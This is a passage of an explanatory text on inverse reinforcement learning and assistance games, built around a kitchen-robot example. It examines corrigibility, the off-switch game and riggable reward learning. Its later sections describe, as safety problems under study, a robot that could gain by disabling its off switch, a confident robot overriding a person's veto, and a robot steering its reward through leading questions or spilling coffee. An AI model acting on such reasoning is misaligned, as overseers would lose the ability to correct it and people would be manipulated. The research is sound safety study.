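Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. After T steps the only leftover is γᵀΦ(s_T), which shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy's total from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same. The long-run value of every action in a state s also falls by the same Φ(s), so the logistic model predicts the same choices as before. (The harmless exploration bonus that Lidayan and colleagues describe has this form too, with histories in place of states.)

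Behaviour also can't show how a reward is divided among the possible results of an action. If the tea cupboard is empty half the time, opening it is worth 6.5 both to a person who gets 10 from tea and 3 from water and to one who gets 13 from tea and nothing from water. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the two most common models of noisy choice and a fixed β, shaping and this kind of redistribution account for all the ambiguity.

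### When the drinks change places

In the earlier example of two cupboards, the tea is on the left and the coffee is on the right. The task has three states: the person is at the counter, has found the tea, or has found the coffee. They open one cupboard, drink what they find, and the task ends. Let γ = 0.9. Reward A describes someone who likes tea. Reward B moves all of the reward from drinking to opening a cupboard, using Φ = 10 for the tea state, −10 for the coffee state and 0 for the counter.

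| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left-hand cupboard | 0 | 9 |
| Open the right-hand cupboard | 0 | −9 |
| Drink the tea | 10 | 0 |
| Drink the coffee | −10 | 0 |
| Total for going left, tea on the left | 9 | 9 |
| Total for going right, coffee on the right | −9 | −9 |
| Total for going left after a swap | −9 | 9 |
| Total for going right after a swap | 9 | −9 |

Under B, the person likes opening the left-hand cupboard and doesn't care what is in it, which is another case of a means mistaken for an end. While the drinks stay where they are, the robot goes left whichever reward it plans with, so it has no reason to find out which is true. After the drinks swap places, the robot goes right if it plans with A, but if it plans with B it still goes left and finds coffee. If it thinks A and B are equally likely, each cupboard now has a mean reward of 0, and learning which reward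 is true would raise its expected reward by 9.

Strictly, the shaping formula attaches the 9 to reaching the tea, so the 9 would move with the tea and the two robots would still agree. The table instead attaches it to opening the left-hand cupboard. Before the swap, opening that cupboard and finding tea always happened together, so nobody could tell the two versions apart from any record of behaviour.

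Even a tiny change in the environment can matter. If a cupboard holds tea half the time, adding a reward of 1,000 for finding tea in it and −1,000 for finding it empty doesn't change a person's behaviour, because the additions average to zero. If the cupboard later holds tea 51% of the time, the same additions make opening it worth 20 more, and larger additions would have a larger effect. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change to the transition function, two reward functions that both fit the old behaviour can be as far apart as their measure of distance allows.

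They prove the same for a change in the discount, provided that actions affect what happens next. In the cupboard example, shaping could give the person 1,800 for finding the coffee and −2,010 for drinking it. With γ = 0.9, the total is −9, as before. With γ = 0.89, it is 11.1, which is more than the 8.9 for tea.

These are worst cases, and a prior that favours small rewards would make such extreme candidates improbable. But that prior wouldn't help the robot reject reward B, because B's numbers are no larger than A's.

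### What removes the ambiguity

A *normalisation* is an added assumption that picks out one of the reward functions that fit the observed choices. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. If the robot knows that water is worth 3, it can calculate from the differences it has measured that tea is worth 10 and coffee −10. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial-fiction readers in which Lee and others (2026) set the reward for quitting at zero.

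Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that if we know the average reward under some reference policy for every state, exactly one bounded reward function fits the person's behaviour. For example, if a policy that picks each drink equally often has an average reward of zero, tea is worth 9, water 2 and coffee −11.

That reward function is correct only if the assumption is true. In the cupboard example, a person who has found a drink can only drink it. Setting the average reward to zero in every state therefore gives drinking no reward, which selects B even if the person likes tea. The model would fit their behaviour perfectly, but only until someone moved the drinks. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest getting a better figure than zero from separate data that records the rewards of the reference policy's actions. If the person rated the tea at 10 and the coffee at −10, and neither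 cupboard was pleasant in itself, the robot would select A.

Comparing two policies requires no normalisation. Shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the difference between two policies is the same under every reward function that fits. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the robot can calculate this difference by using the logarithms of the person's choice probabilities in place of the reward. They use the economists' model, in which people allow for their own future randomness when they plan. For the three drinks the logarithms are −0.62, −1.11 and −2.01, and dividing the gap between tea and coffee by β gives 20 again. The robot can also use the logarithms to predict what the person would do if one drink were no longer available, but not if the drinks changed places.

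#### Watching in more than one environment

To find out whether A or B is true, the robot can swap the drinks, tell the person, and watch. With β as before, the person will now open the right-hand cupboard on 78% of mornings if A is true and on 22% if B is true. Each time they open it, the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of about 3.5.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates *representational* ambiguity, such as the choice of unit, from *experimental* ambiguity, which observing the agent in other environments can remove. If the learner can choose these environments freely, the number it needs grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. Halving the acceptable error therefore adds only a constant number of environments.

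*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents who share a reward function and choose noisily in two environments with different transitions or discounts. Behaviour in either environment alone is consistent with many shaping terms, but fewer rewards fit the behaviour in both. If the environments differ in the right way, only an added constant remains undetermined. The constant makes no difference to behaviour in a task that never ends, but it can affect an agent that decides when to stop, because a bonus for every step gives the agent a reason to continue.

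The environments also have to differ enough for A and B to predict measurably different choices. Suppose the change swaps the drinks between cupboards on only 1% of mornings. A then predicts that the person goes left 77.3% of the time, and B predicts 77.7%. The robot would need to observe about 37,000 mornings before that gap was twice its standard error.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to any number of experts and to transition probabilities that the observer knows only approximately. It also reports that identification can fail when the environment includes variables that the experts' actions don't affect, such as the weather. If a sunny morning adds the same amount to someone's enjoyment of every drink, their choice of drink can't reveal how large that amount is. This missing information doesn't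 matter to a robot that can't change the weather either.

### Telling values from mistakes

All of these methods assume that the observer knows how people turn their rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They give the observer perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state, so that more observation can't help. Their argument has six steps:

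1. A person's policy comes from a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is the rule, biases included, that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the person's policy.
2. Every reward function fits with some planner. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
3. The observer might prefer the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.
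4. Any pair that fits is enough to generate the policy, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
5. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. The person might want nothing and act out a fixed routine. They might want only to do whatever they in fact do. Or they might want to avoid doing it and fail every time.
6. The pair that people would consider reasonable has a longer description, because it must also say which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

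A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs, and it can't reliably separate a reasonable pair from its opposite. If (p, R) fits a person's choices, so does the reward −R with a planner that applies p to the negative of whatever reward it receives. Someone who takes tea every morning may prefer tea and choose well, or prefer coffee and choose as badly as possible. The logistic model has the same symmetry for a single choice, since changing the sign of every reward and of β doesn't change its predictions. Choices therefore can't confirm a robot's assumption that β is positive.

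Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture step 6 but don't prove it. Their evidence is that human bias is complicated and that people disagree about what counts as rational. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to specify both this effect and how it varies between goods. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, and a person can change their mind after hearing an argument.

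The lengths also depend on the programming language. The argument assumes a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Even then, "similar" lengths can differ enough to matter. If a pair and its opposite differ by ten bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit favours the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1, and the proof doesn't establish which one is shorter.

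Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the absurd pairs remain simple when running time counts as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs in step 5, but other pairs could divide the complexity in whatever proportion the rule requires.

#### Assumptions and other evidence

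Armstrong and Mindermann think inference may still be possible. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. A machine could start with the same ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set will be enough.

One option is to assume the reward in a setting where it seems obvious, and learn about the person's planning there. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and others (2025) of professional tennis players, which assumes that a server wants to win the game. This lets the researchers infer what servers believe about their chances with each kind of serve. Using the result to interpret other choices would require also assuming that the person thinks about those choices in a similar way.

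The observer could also look at how the person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may call because she wants his money and thinks she has the better hand, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks his hand is better. If she were a computer program, the code could show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when she expected to win or when she expected to lose. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain.

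Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, so it helps only if the observer assumes that people usually try to say what they want. That assumption is reasonable, and the kitchen robot has relied on it throughout. The argument shows that some such assumption is necessary, but not that it has to be elaborate.

### Confidence in a false reward

Some wrong assumptions about how people choose do little harm. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong value of β leaves the inferred ranking of policies correct, as long as the true β is the same in every state. Errors in the shape of the choice model can distort that ranking, but the logistic model still finds the best policy if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Under the same conditions, a model that assumes perfect choice cannot identify the best policy. If the person sometimes takes each of the three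 drinks, it implies that all three are equally good.

Errors about the discount or the transition function are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate find that even mild ones can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Suppose tea takes ten minutes to make and water is ready at once. A person values tea at 10 and water at 3, but they are impatient in the morning and discount by a factor of 0.85 per minute. Tea in ten minutes is worth 1.97 to them now, so they take water 51.8% of the time. The robot assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and gives equal odds to tea being worth 10 or 2. It would expect the person to take water 39.7% of the time if tea were worth 10, and 52.1% if it were worth 2. The second figure is closer to what the person does, so after 100 mornings the odds typically favour the false value of 2 by about 20 to 1, and after 500 by about 3 million to 1.

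More data makes the problem worse, and checking the robot's predictions would hardly reveal it. The frequency of water predicted from the false reward is off by only 0.3 percentage points, an error that would take more than 100,000 mornings to detect. But a robot that accepted the false reward would bring water even when the tea was already made, and would lose 7 each time.

The theorems concern worst cases, so they do not show how often errors of this size occur with real people. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and others (2021), who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that more accurate models reduce them. They also cite Shah and others (2019), who tried to learn the model of behaviour from data instead of assuming it and had serious practical difficulties.

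A change of environment would expose the mistake in the kitchen example. If the robot offers the person water or tea that is ready to drink, they take the tea 62% of the time, whereas the false reward predicts 48%. The true reward predicts this choice correctly but, combined with the wrong discount, fails to explain the person's choices on mornings when tea takes ten minutes. Neither reward fits both sets of choices, so the robot has evidence that its model of the person is wrong.

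## Learning the reward while acting alongside a person

When the kitchen robot inferred a reward by watching, the person behaved as though it weren't there. Someone who knows that a robot is learning can teach it, for example by showing it where the spare coffee is, and the robot can make itself useful before it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*:

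- A person and a robot act in the same environment, and the next state depends on what both of them do.
- Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's.
- The person knows θ, which stands for their preferences. The robot starts with a prior over θ.

In the kitchen example, θ specifies which row of the table is true. The robot aims to get the person what they want. If it copied a coffee drinker's reward function instead, it would try to get coffee for itself.

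The game contains no separate reward for teaching or learning. The person gains by teaching because the robot then helps them better, and the robot gains by learning for the same reason. (With several people this can break down, since some may gain by misleading the robot, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*.)

### Planning for two

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single planner can find the best pair. The planner acts as a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. The person applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator updates its beliefs from what the person does. This is planning over beliefs, as before, but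 the planner also chooses how the person will reveal their preferences. The best pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state, the robot's beliefs and, for the person, θ.

The reduction makes planning much easier. Planning for two players with private information is usually harder because each may have seen a different history. Here θ is the only private information, so the planner's hidden state is just a state paired with a candidate θ.

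If the person can say "tea" or "coffee", the coordinator has four rules to choose from: name the drink you want, name the other one, always say "tea", or always say "coffee". The first two are equally good, as long as the robot knows which one the person is following. If the person names the drink they want and the robot expects the opposite, it serves the wrong drink every time. The proof assumes that the person and the robot agree on a rule in advance, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't specify how they would do so.

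*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a person and an assistant can learn to coordinate over many rounds. The person's preference can change from round to round, and the assistant sees the person's action and the resulting reward but not the preference. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The paper gives algorithms that avoid searching all of these pairs. In the long run, players using them earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. But the person has to follow an algorithm too, so the result doesn't show how well an assistant would do with ordinary users.

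#### Teaching by example

The best way for a person to teach a robot their preferences can be to choose an action with a lower immediate reward. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

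Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot had lower regret after demonstrations designed to teach it than after expert demonstrations. An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else.

The robot can also change what it can learn from the person's choices. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) show in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* that a learner can infer a shared reward efficiently when its policy strongly affects where its partner's actions lead. For example, swapping the drinks in the two cupboards changes which drink the person gets from each.

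### Helping before the learning is finished

A robot that learns the reward before acting has to decide what to ask before it knows which answers it will need, while an assistant that learns as it acts can wait to ask until it needs the answer. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, cite Shah and others (2020) for the point that such an assistant can reduce the uncertainty that affects its next decisions.

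Suppose the person is still asleep. Both hot drinks need boiled water, the kettle takes four minutes to boil, and each minute the person has to wait lowers the reward by 0.5. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts waits for the person to get up, asks, and then boils the kettle. With a perfect answer, it gets 10 − 2 = 8. An assistant can boil the kettle while still in doubt, because this keeps both options open, and ask afterwards, which is worth 10. If the assistant brewed tea straight away, its expected reward would be only 2.

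The assistant can also skip irrelevant questions. If the person might take milk in tea but never in coffee, it needs to ask about milk only after hearing "tea". An assistant that tried to learn the whole reward before acting would ask about milk every time.

### An assistant that builds houses

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, often with ten or fewer candidate rewards. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ candidate rewards. In it, an assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person can see the plan. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

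With so many candidates, the assistant can't apply Bayes' rule to them one by one. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network on simulated games, using plans that the trainers know. The network has four outputs:

- which actions look promising
- how much reward to expect from here on
- which block belongs in each position
- what the person will do next

During training, the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess. AlphaZero had both the rules and the reward, whereas this assistant knows what happens when someone places a block but has to predict the building plan and what the person will do.

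Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't plan ahead. Most of the assistant's early block placements were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best PPO version, which received reward only for its own moves, built 7% of the house. The researchers warn that rewarding the assistant this way could be dangerous, because it may gain by stopping the person from acting. AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the simulated person's block changes from 200 to 158, while the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. It did just as well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so extra computation during use doesn't explain its advantage.

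The quality of the assistant also depended on how the person was simulated. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared several models with their behavior. Models that chose actions almost entirely for reward, one of them close to the logistic choice model, predicted people badly and built much faster than they did. Models that only imitated people predicted them well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. A mixture of imitation and planning roughly matched people's speed and produced the best assistants. The table gives results with that mixture simulating the person.

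| Assistant | Block changes by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what builders do | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated the three helpers 1.7, 3.1 and 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and they needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others like them. The study is small, and its houses came from the same collection as the training houses, though no house was in both sets. It also didn't test an assistant trained with full reinforcement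 learning from human feedback, because people would find it hard to rate single moves such as a step to the left.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketched a version for language models but had not built it. Messages would be the actions, one model would simulate a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because a question that brings no immediate reward could improve the final result.

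#### Assistance without a reward function

*Empowerment* methods aim to help a person without working out what they want. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the assistant tries to increase the influence of the person's actions on what happens later. It measures this influence by mutual information, the average number of bits that the person's present action reveals about a future state. If someone presses two buttons equally often and each brings a different drink, their influence is 1 bit, but it is zero if both buttons bring tea.

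The method did better than earlier ones on synthetic tests and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Over a long enough horizon, greater influence provably guarantees the person a higher minimum reward on average. The proof assumes, unrealistically, that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. For example, a lamp with eight colours gives someone who uses them all equally 3 bits of influence, three times as much as a choice between tea and coffee, even if they hardly care about the colour.

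### Letting the person veto the drink

Now take water off the menu. The robot can serve tea at once, or it can say that it is about to serve tea and let the person stop it. A vetoed drink is worth 0. With the robot's usual probability of 0.6 that the person wants tea:

- serve tea at once: 2, as before
- let a perfect judge veto it: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- let an 80% reliable judge veto it: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4

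Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this kind of comparison to study when a robot would leave its off switch working. If U is the value of the proposed action and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it:

gain from deferring = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

The last term is what the robot could get on its own by acting or doing nothing. If the person judges perfectly, the gain is never negative, because free evidence never has negative value. If the switch worked at random, like a power cut, the gain could never be positive. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only because the person's decision is evidence about U.

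If the judge is right with probability p, deferring is worth 10p − 4, so below 60% reliability the robot does better by serving tea at once. In this example, deferring is better only when the judge is more reliable than the robot's own best guess. A robot that was certain about tea would defer only to a judge who never made mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people sometimes err, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring can be wrong. Their example is a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

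Designers could make the robot defer more by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, but its help would be worth less. After one "tea" answer, the robot should assign a probability of 0.86 to the person wanting tea, and serving tea is worth 7.14. If its designers held that probability at 0.6, it would defer to a person who judges correctly 80% of the time and get only 6.57. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

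They also point out that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, find out for certain which drink the person wants, and then serve it. That would be worth 10, compared with 6 for deferring to a perfect judge. So a robot with another way to learn may have a reason to keep the switch disabled until it has finished.

When an assistant only gives advice, the person can always reject it. De Peuter and Kaski tested an assistant that infers a person's biases as well as their reward, so that it can account for advice they would wrongly reject. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing inventory, it earned more reward for the person than systems that learned the reward and then took over. A version that could also act by itself did better still, but the person gave up some control.

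#### Corrections that the robot misreads

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction. A robot that would accept correction can still fail to recognise it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot each have one block left to place. The finished shape might need both blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. A person who wants the first shape must start at the side, but one who wants the second can start in either place.

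Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.3 and assumes that the person ignores it when choosing where to build. A block at the side is twice as likely under the first shape, so seeing one raises that shape's probability to 0.46. That is still below half, so the robot completes the second shape, as it also does if the person starts on top. The person cannot get the first shape if its prior probability is below one third.

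As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects the person to think about how it will respond. It treats a block at the side as a signal for the first shape and a block on top as a signal for the second. The person loses nothing by sending either signal, and if both the person and the robot are perfectly rational, they always build the right shape.

This works less well if the person actually ignores the robot. Someone who wants the second shape will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong one. If 30% of people want the first shape and the robot's prior matches this, the new robot is right 65% of the time with people who ignore it, while the original robot is right 70% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the new robot still gives people more control, because someone who has learned the signals can get either shape.

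### Evidence the agent can influence

An agent that acts while it learns can affect its own evidence. If it interprets that evidence correctly, though, it can't expect to move its beliefs in a direction of its choosing. For any action a, its average posterior for R is:

Σ P(E | a) · P(R | E, a) = Σ P(E | R, a) · P(R) = P(R)

The sums run over everything the agent might observe. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of the possible observations add up to 1. For the question "tea or coffee?", the average is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.6, which is the robot's prior.

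Now suppose the robot asks "Tea, as usual?" Tea drinkers say yes 95% of the time, and coffee drinkers say yes 70% of the time out of politeness. If the robot knows this, a yes raises its probability for tea only to 0.67 and a no lowers it to 0.2, so its average posterior stays at the prior of 0.6. If it treats the reply as an ordinary 80% reliable answer, the average rises to 0.77.

A robot that makes this mistake won't necessarily exploit it. If it also uses the 80% model to predict the replies, it expects no shift, so it has no reason to prefer the leading question. The danger comes when an agent can predict the replies better than its learning rule interprets them, and aims to score well on whatever reward the rule produces.

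Suppose the rule simply adopts the person's answer as the reward function. The coffee machine is old, so even a coffee drinker gets only 4 from a cup, while a tea drinker gets 10 from tea. The robot scores better if the answer is "tea":

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is "tea" | 56% | 85% |
| Robot's expected score | 7.36 | 9.10 |
| Person's expected reward | 4.08 | 3.08 |

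*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent can push it towards a reward function the agent prefers. Armstrong had raised a similar concern in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), where an agent that updates its values also selects its future values.

A riggable process can lead the agent to choose an action that is worse than an available alternative under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the robot can guarantee the answer "tea" by spilling the coffee first, which lowers the reward by 1 whatever the person likes. It then scores 9, more than the 7.36 it expects from asking the neutral question, so it spills the coffee. But both tea and coffee drinkers would be better off if it just served tea.

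A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment and not on what the agent does. Assistance games are uninfluenceable because θ doesn't change during play, so the robot gains nothing by getting a person who wants coffee to say "tea". In some other processes, the agent can affect which reward function it ends up with, but not the average reward function. For example, it might choose which of two fair coins decides an indifferent person's order.

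*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* also describes a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent tries to maximize the reward function it would have learned had it behaved in some standard way. If the standard is to ask the neutral question, asking a leading question only gives the agent weaker evidence of how the person would have answered the neutral one. The agent then needs a good model of the person to work out that answer.

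### When there is nothing left to learn

After one "tea" answer, the robot is 86% sure about tea and no longer gains by deferring to a person who is right 80% of the time. If the person then vetoes the tea, the robot's confidence falls back to 60%. Tea is still worth 2 on average, which is more than nothing, so the robot would serve it despite the veto.

Designers hope that an agent uncertain about its reward will let people switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. Critics of this safety method reply that the agent would do better to learn that information by observing people and then carry on. Once it has learned all it can, they argue, it no longer has that reason to defer. They call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about it between MIRI, the research organisation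 associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

The 2022 essay describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer. But it has no doubt about making paperclips, so people's objections to the paperclips themselves would not change its mind.

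Defenders of reward uncertainty answer that the prior is at fault in such cases. An agent has a reason to listen to people while it is still unsure what they want. If the candidate rewards include what people really want, and the evidence is enough to identify it, the agent will know what they want once it has finished learning, and overruling a mistaken veto will then benefit them. On this view, an agent can be aligned, meaning it does what people want, without being corrigible.

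The critics can accept all of this and still object that an agent that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring when it becomes confident, even in the wrong reward. Designers would therefore need a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited data, and many of the critics doubt that anyone can write one. They wanted corrigibility as a safeguard in case the procedure was wrong.

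The impatient tea drinker shows how this could happen. A robot with the wrong discount factor reached odds of about 3 million to 1 in favour of a false reward, and it would bring water even when the tea was ready. Suppose the person objects, and an objection is four times as likely if the robot is wrong as if it is right. The odds would still be about 750,000 to 1. Eleven independent objections would bring them below even, so the robot could recover. But if it gave the true reward zero probability, or attributed the objections to a habit of complaining, no number of objections would correct it.

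The two sides largely agree about how such an agent would behave, but they disagree about how far designers can trust its prior and its model of people. The veto calculation gives a way to compare the risks. A robot that is 96% sure about tea expects 9.2 from serving it and 7.6 from deferring to a judge who is right 80% of the time, so by its own beliefs a permanent veto loses 1.6 per drink. But if its designers doubt its model and think it is right less than 80% of the time, they should want to keep the veto, however sure the robot is. The robot's uncertainty won't give it a reason to comply, so they would have to build in the veto some other way.

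Developers can train a deep neural network in an assistance game, but training selects for high scores, which a network may achieve without weighing up possible rewards or treating objections as evidence. AssistanceZero has a separate output that predicts the person's goal, so its developers can at least inspect that prediction. A language model trained on the same kind of game might have no such output.

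## What the values of a group can mean

Suppose the kitchen robot, which has served only one person so far, moves to a house with ten residents and has to fill one large urn with tea, coffee or water for all of them. Six residents want tea and four want coffee, and the rewards are those in the original table. Averaged over the residents, tea is worth 2, coffee −2 and water 3. The robot got the same three numbers when it was 60% sure that one person wanted tea, so it chooses water again.

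With one person, asking first raises the robot's expected reward from 3 to 10 if the answer is perfect. If the robot asks all ten residents, six say "tea" and four say "coffee", and water still has the highest average reward. The residents disagree, and the 60% is now the share who want tea, which more evidence doesn't change.

Asking becomes useful again if the robot can serve separate cups, because it then needs to know who wants what. Asking also helps if the robot is unsure how many people want tea. Suppose it thinks five or seven of the ten do, with equal probability. Tea's mean reward is still 2, but if seven want tea, the average rises to 4, which is more than water's 3. Counting the tea drinkers first would therefore raise the expected average from 3 to 3.5.

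*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) notes that merging several accounts of one reward is similar in many ways to combining several people's utilities. But if two accounts of what one person wants conflict, at least one is wrong, whereas a tea drinker and a coffee drinker can both be right about what they prefer.

### Five meanings

"The values of a group" can refer to any of these:

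- one reward function that all members share, with differences in their behaviour put down to noise
- a distribution of rewards, which records how many members have each reward function
- a few subgroups, each with its own reward function
- an aggregate objective, which is a single reward function built from the members' rewards by some rule, such as adding them up
- norms, which are rules that members enforce on one another

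The table applies them to three cases. The first is the house as described. The second is the same house, except that the four coffee drinkers care twice as much, so coffee is worth 20 to each of them, tea −20 and water 6. The third is a group of ten people who all drive to work because everyone else does. For the norms, suppose that residents fetch their own drinks, and that the tea drinkers hate the smell of coffee and scold anyone who makes it. Being scolded lowers a person's reward by 8.

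| Meaning | Six want tea, four want coffee | The four care twice as much | Everyone drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | Everyone probably wants tea | Everyone probably wants tea | Everyone likes driving |
| Distribution of rewards | 60% want tea, 40% coffee | Same shares, larger rewards for the 40% | All prefer driving while the others drive |
| Subgroups | A tea group and a coffee group | The same two groups | One group |
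| Aggregate (sum) | Water 30, tea 20, coffee −20 | Water 42, coffee 20, tea −20 | All by bus 80, all driving 40 |
| Norms | Nobody makes coffee | Coffee drinkers break the rule | None |

A robot that assumes one shared reward treats the ten answers as noisy reports of the same fact. If it thinks each answer is 80% reliable, six "teas" and four "coffees" raise its odds for tea from 1.5:1 to 24:1. It then expects an average reward of 9.2 from tea but gets 2. With a hundred residents split the same way, its odds would exceed a trillion to one. Asking everyone again would expose the mistake, because the same six people would say "tea". If the differences were noise, the chance of all ten repeating their answers would be about 0.04%.

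A distribution of rewards avoids this error and lets the robot predict what a new resident is likely to want, but it leaves open what should go in the urn.

Dividing a group into subgroups is one way to summarise the distribution of its members' values. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that members of a society largely agree on what each value means but give the values different weights. Their algorithm sorts people into clusters, each with its own weights and policy. They score the result on *representativeness*, how often a cluster's weights rank two options the way its members do, and on *conciseness*, how often the two most similar clusters disagree. In the house, a single tea cluster would have a representativeness of 0.6, because coffee drinkers rank every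 pair of drinks the other way round. Separate clusters for tea and coffee would score 1 on both measures. But the weights in each cluster add up to 1, so they can't show whether one group cares twice as much as another about everything.

Setting one objective for a group requires describing what its members value and deciding how much each member counts. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a framework that separates the two tasks in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It first identifies the relevant values, then estimates each person's priorities, and finally combines those priorities.

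They treat norms separately, as constraints on which agreements are acceptable. A norm can rule out coffee without ranking tea against water. It can also hide what people want. Suppose a coffee drinker values coffee at 10 and water at 3, but expects a scolding for making coffee, which takes away 8. Coffee is then worth 10 − 8 = 2, so the coffee drinker takes water, and a robot that watches the kitchen might conclude that nobody likes coffee. If the coffee drinkers care twice as much about their drinks, coffee is worth 20 − 8 = 12 and water 6, so they make coffee despite the scolding.

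### When everyone drives because everyone else does

Suppose each of the ten commuters gets the following reward, depending on what the other nine do:

| | The others drive | The others take the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 4 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 1 | 8 |

When everyone drives, few buses run, and anyone who switched to the bus alone would drop from 4 to 1. When everyone takes the bus, buses are frequent, and anyone who switched to a car alone would drop from 8 to 6. No one gains by switching alone in either case, but everyone is better off when they all take the bus.

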